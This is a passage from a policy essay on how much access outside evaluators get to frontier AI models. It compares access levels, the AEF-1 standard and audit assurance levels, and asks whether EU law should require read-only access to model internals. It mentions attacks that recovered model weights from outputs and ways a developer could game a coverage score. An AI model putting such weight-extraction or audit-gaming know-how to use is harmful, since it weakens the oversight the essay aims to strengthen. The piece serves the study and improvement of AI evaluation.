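AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a release with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation results. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum under the Code and that AL2 is clearly feasible for frontier companies today. Their view of how the levels correspond to the Code has no legal force, and they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that the levels will need updating.

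Coverage testing falls between AL2 and AL3. Charnock and colleagues count read-only activations as grey-box access, but their list for AL2 omits them, and they first appear at AL3 with gradients. A developer that follows the table could therefore treat a request for activations from one hidden layer as a request for the most experimental kind of access.

This is probably because Charnock and colleagues built AL2 from access companies had already offered, such as fine-tuning and word probabilities, and had found no case of outside evaluators using white-box access on a closed model. The levels reflect what developers were used to rather than how much each kind of access reveals. For instance, an interface that returns only feature bits reveals less about a model's design than word probabilities do, so it would fit better at AL2.

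If Goodfire's work inside OpenAI makes it normal for outside companies to analyse a closed model's internals, such access becomes harder to call experimental, at least for developers of OpenAI's size. OpenAI could reply that Goodfire is helping its researchers and not evaluating the model independently.

Real arrangements can also mix levels, and Charnock and colleagues allow companies to offer a different level for each aspect of access. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is long enough for AL3 and includes training data, but its access to the model itself is closer to AL1 because the published terms don't include activations. Reporting only "AL1" or "AL3" for such a pilot would mislead readers.

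### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues describe one of these conditions as "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. The Forum recommends fine-tuning access for models that customers can fine-tune.

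Under this wording, the access a tester should get depends on the claim the tester wants to make. A tester measuring how often a model refuses requests for malware needs only its replies, but one measuring what share of the model's features a test suite activated needs activations or feature lists. A developer that agreed to the second evaluation under AEF-1 should therefore have to supply them, though it can still decline the evaluation. Transluce's report on its OpenAI pilot could show how the standard works when a request for deeper access fails.

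Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for something else, the confidence that readers can have in an audit's conclusions. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
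- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

They want auditors to have secure access to model internals, in proportion to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. More access does not always mean more assurance. A tester who gets full activations from a developer's server may have to take more on trust than one who gets only feature bits from an attested enclave. A report on coverage testing should therefore describe both the access and the checks on it.

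Charnock and colleagues' levels apply only to models, while the assurance levels also apply to companies. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion about a company's risk, because harm also depends on computing hardware, internal use and who makes safety decisions. A coverage score does not measure these other factors, even if it is perfect.

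### Should the law require access to internals?

The main argument for a legal requirement is that voluntary arrangements rarely include activations. Even among OpenAI's agreements under the voluntary White House accord, only Goodfire's clearly covers internals. A company that opens its models to outsiders also has to pay for staff and security checks and may face delays, while its competitors avoid these burdens. A common rule would spread them more evenly.

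Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would reduce false negatives, where a dangerous capability goes undetected, and make it harder for developers to report only their best results. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak evidence for access to internals, because the access companies have volunteered is mostly shallow.

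Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers used outputs or gradients to recover parts of a model, and in some cases even its weights. The Code reflects this security concern. Its signatories promise adequate access, but they also promise to limit who can reach unreleased weights and how much data an interface returns, and external evaluators may have to pass background checks. Technical safeguards could resolve much of this conflict between access and security for coverage testing, but a regulator with employee-level access would become an attractive target for attackers. According to The Decoder, when journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect access to frontier models, its spokesperson gave no specifics.

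Trade secrets are harder to protect, since no safeguard can erase what a tester learned at a previous developer. For coverage testing, though, the most serious objection seems to be that the methods are immature. SAEs did poorly in the auditing games. The coverage score also depends on the dictionary, so a developer could meet a legal minimum by choosing a smaller dictionary. A law written around today's SAEs might also force companies to maintain tools that researchers had abandoned.

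This is a good reason not to write a particular method or score into law, but a weaker reason to deny access, because outsiders need access to find out whether the methods work on frontier models. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose, for the higher assurance levels, funding research and early pilots at the most advanced companies before anyone depends on the results.

Without amending the Act, the AI Office could publish guidance on when activations count as appropriate and treat read-only access to one layer, or to a list of active features, separately from gradients and weights. It could also ask signatories to record each request for deeper access that they refuse, with the reason, in the report they already send it before release. Transluce plans to keep a similar record for its pilot. The AI Office could then see whether developers refuse activation requests because of a specific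 security problem or routinely, and decide whether to use Article 92.
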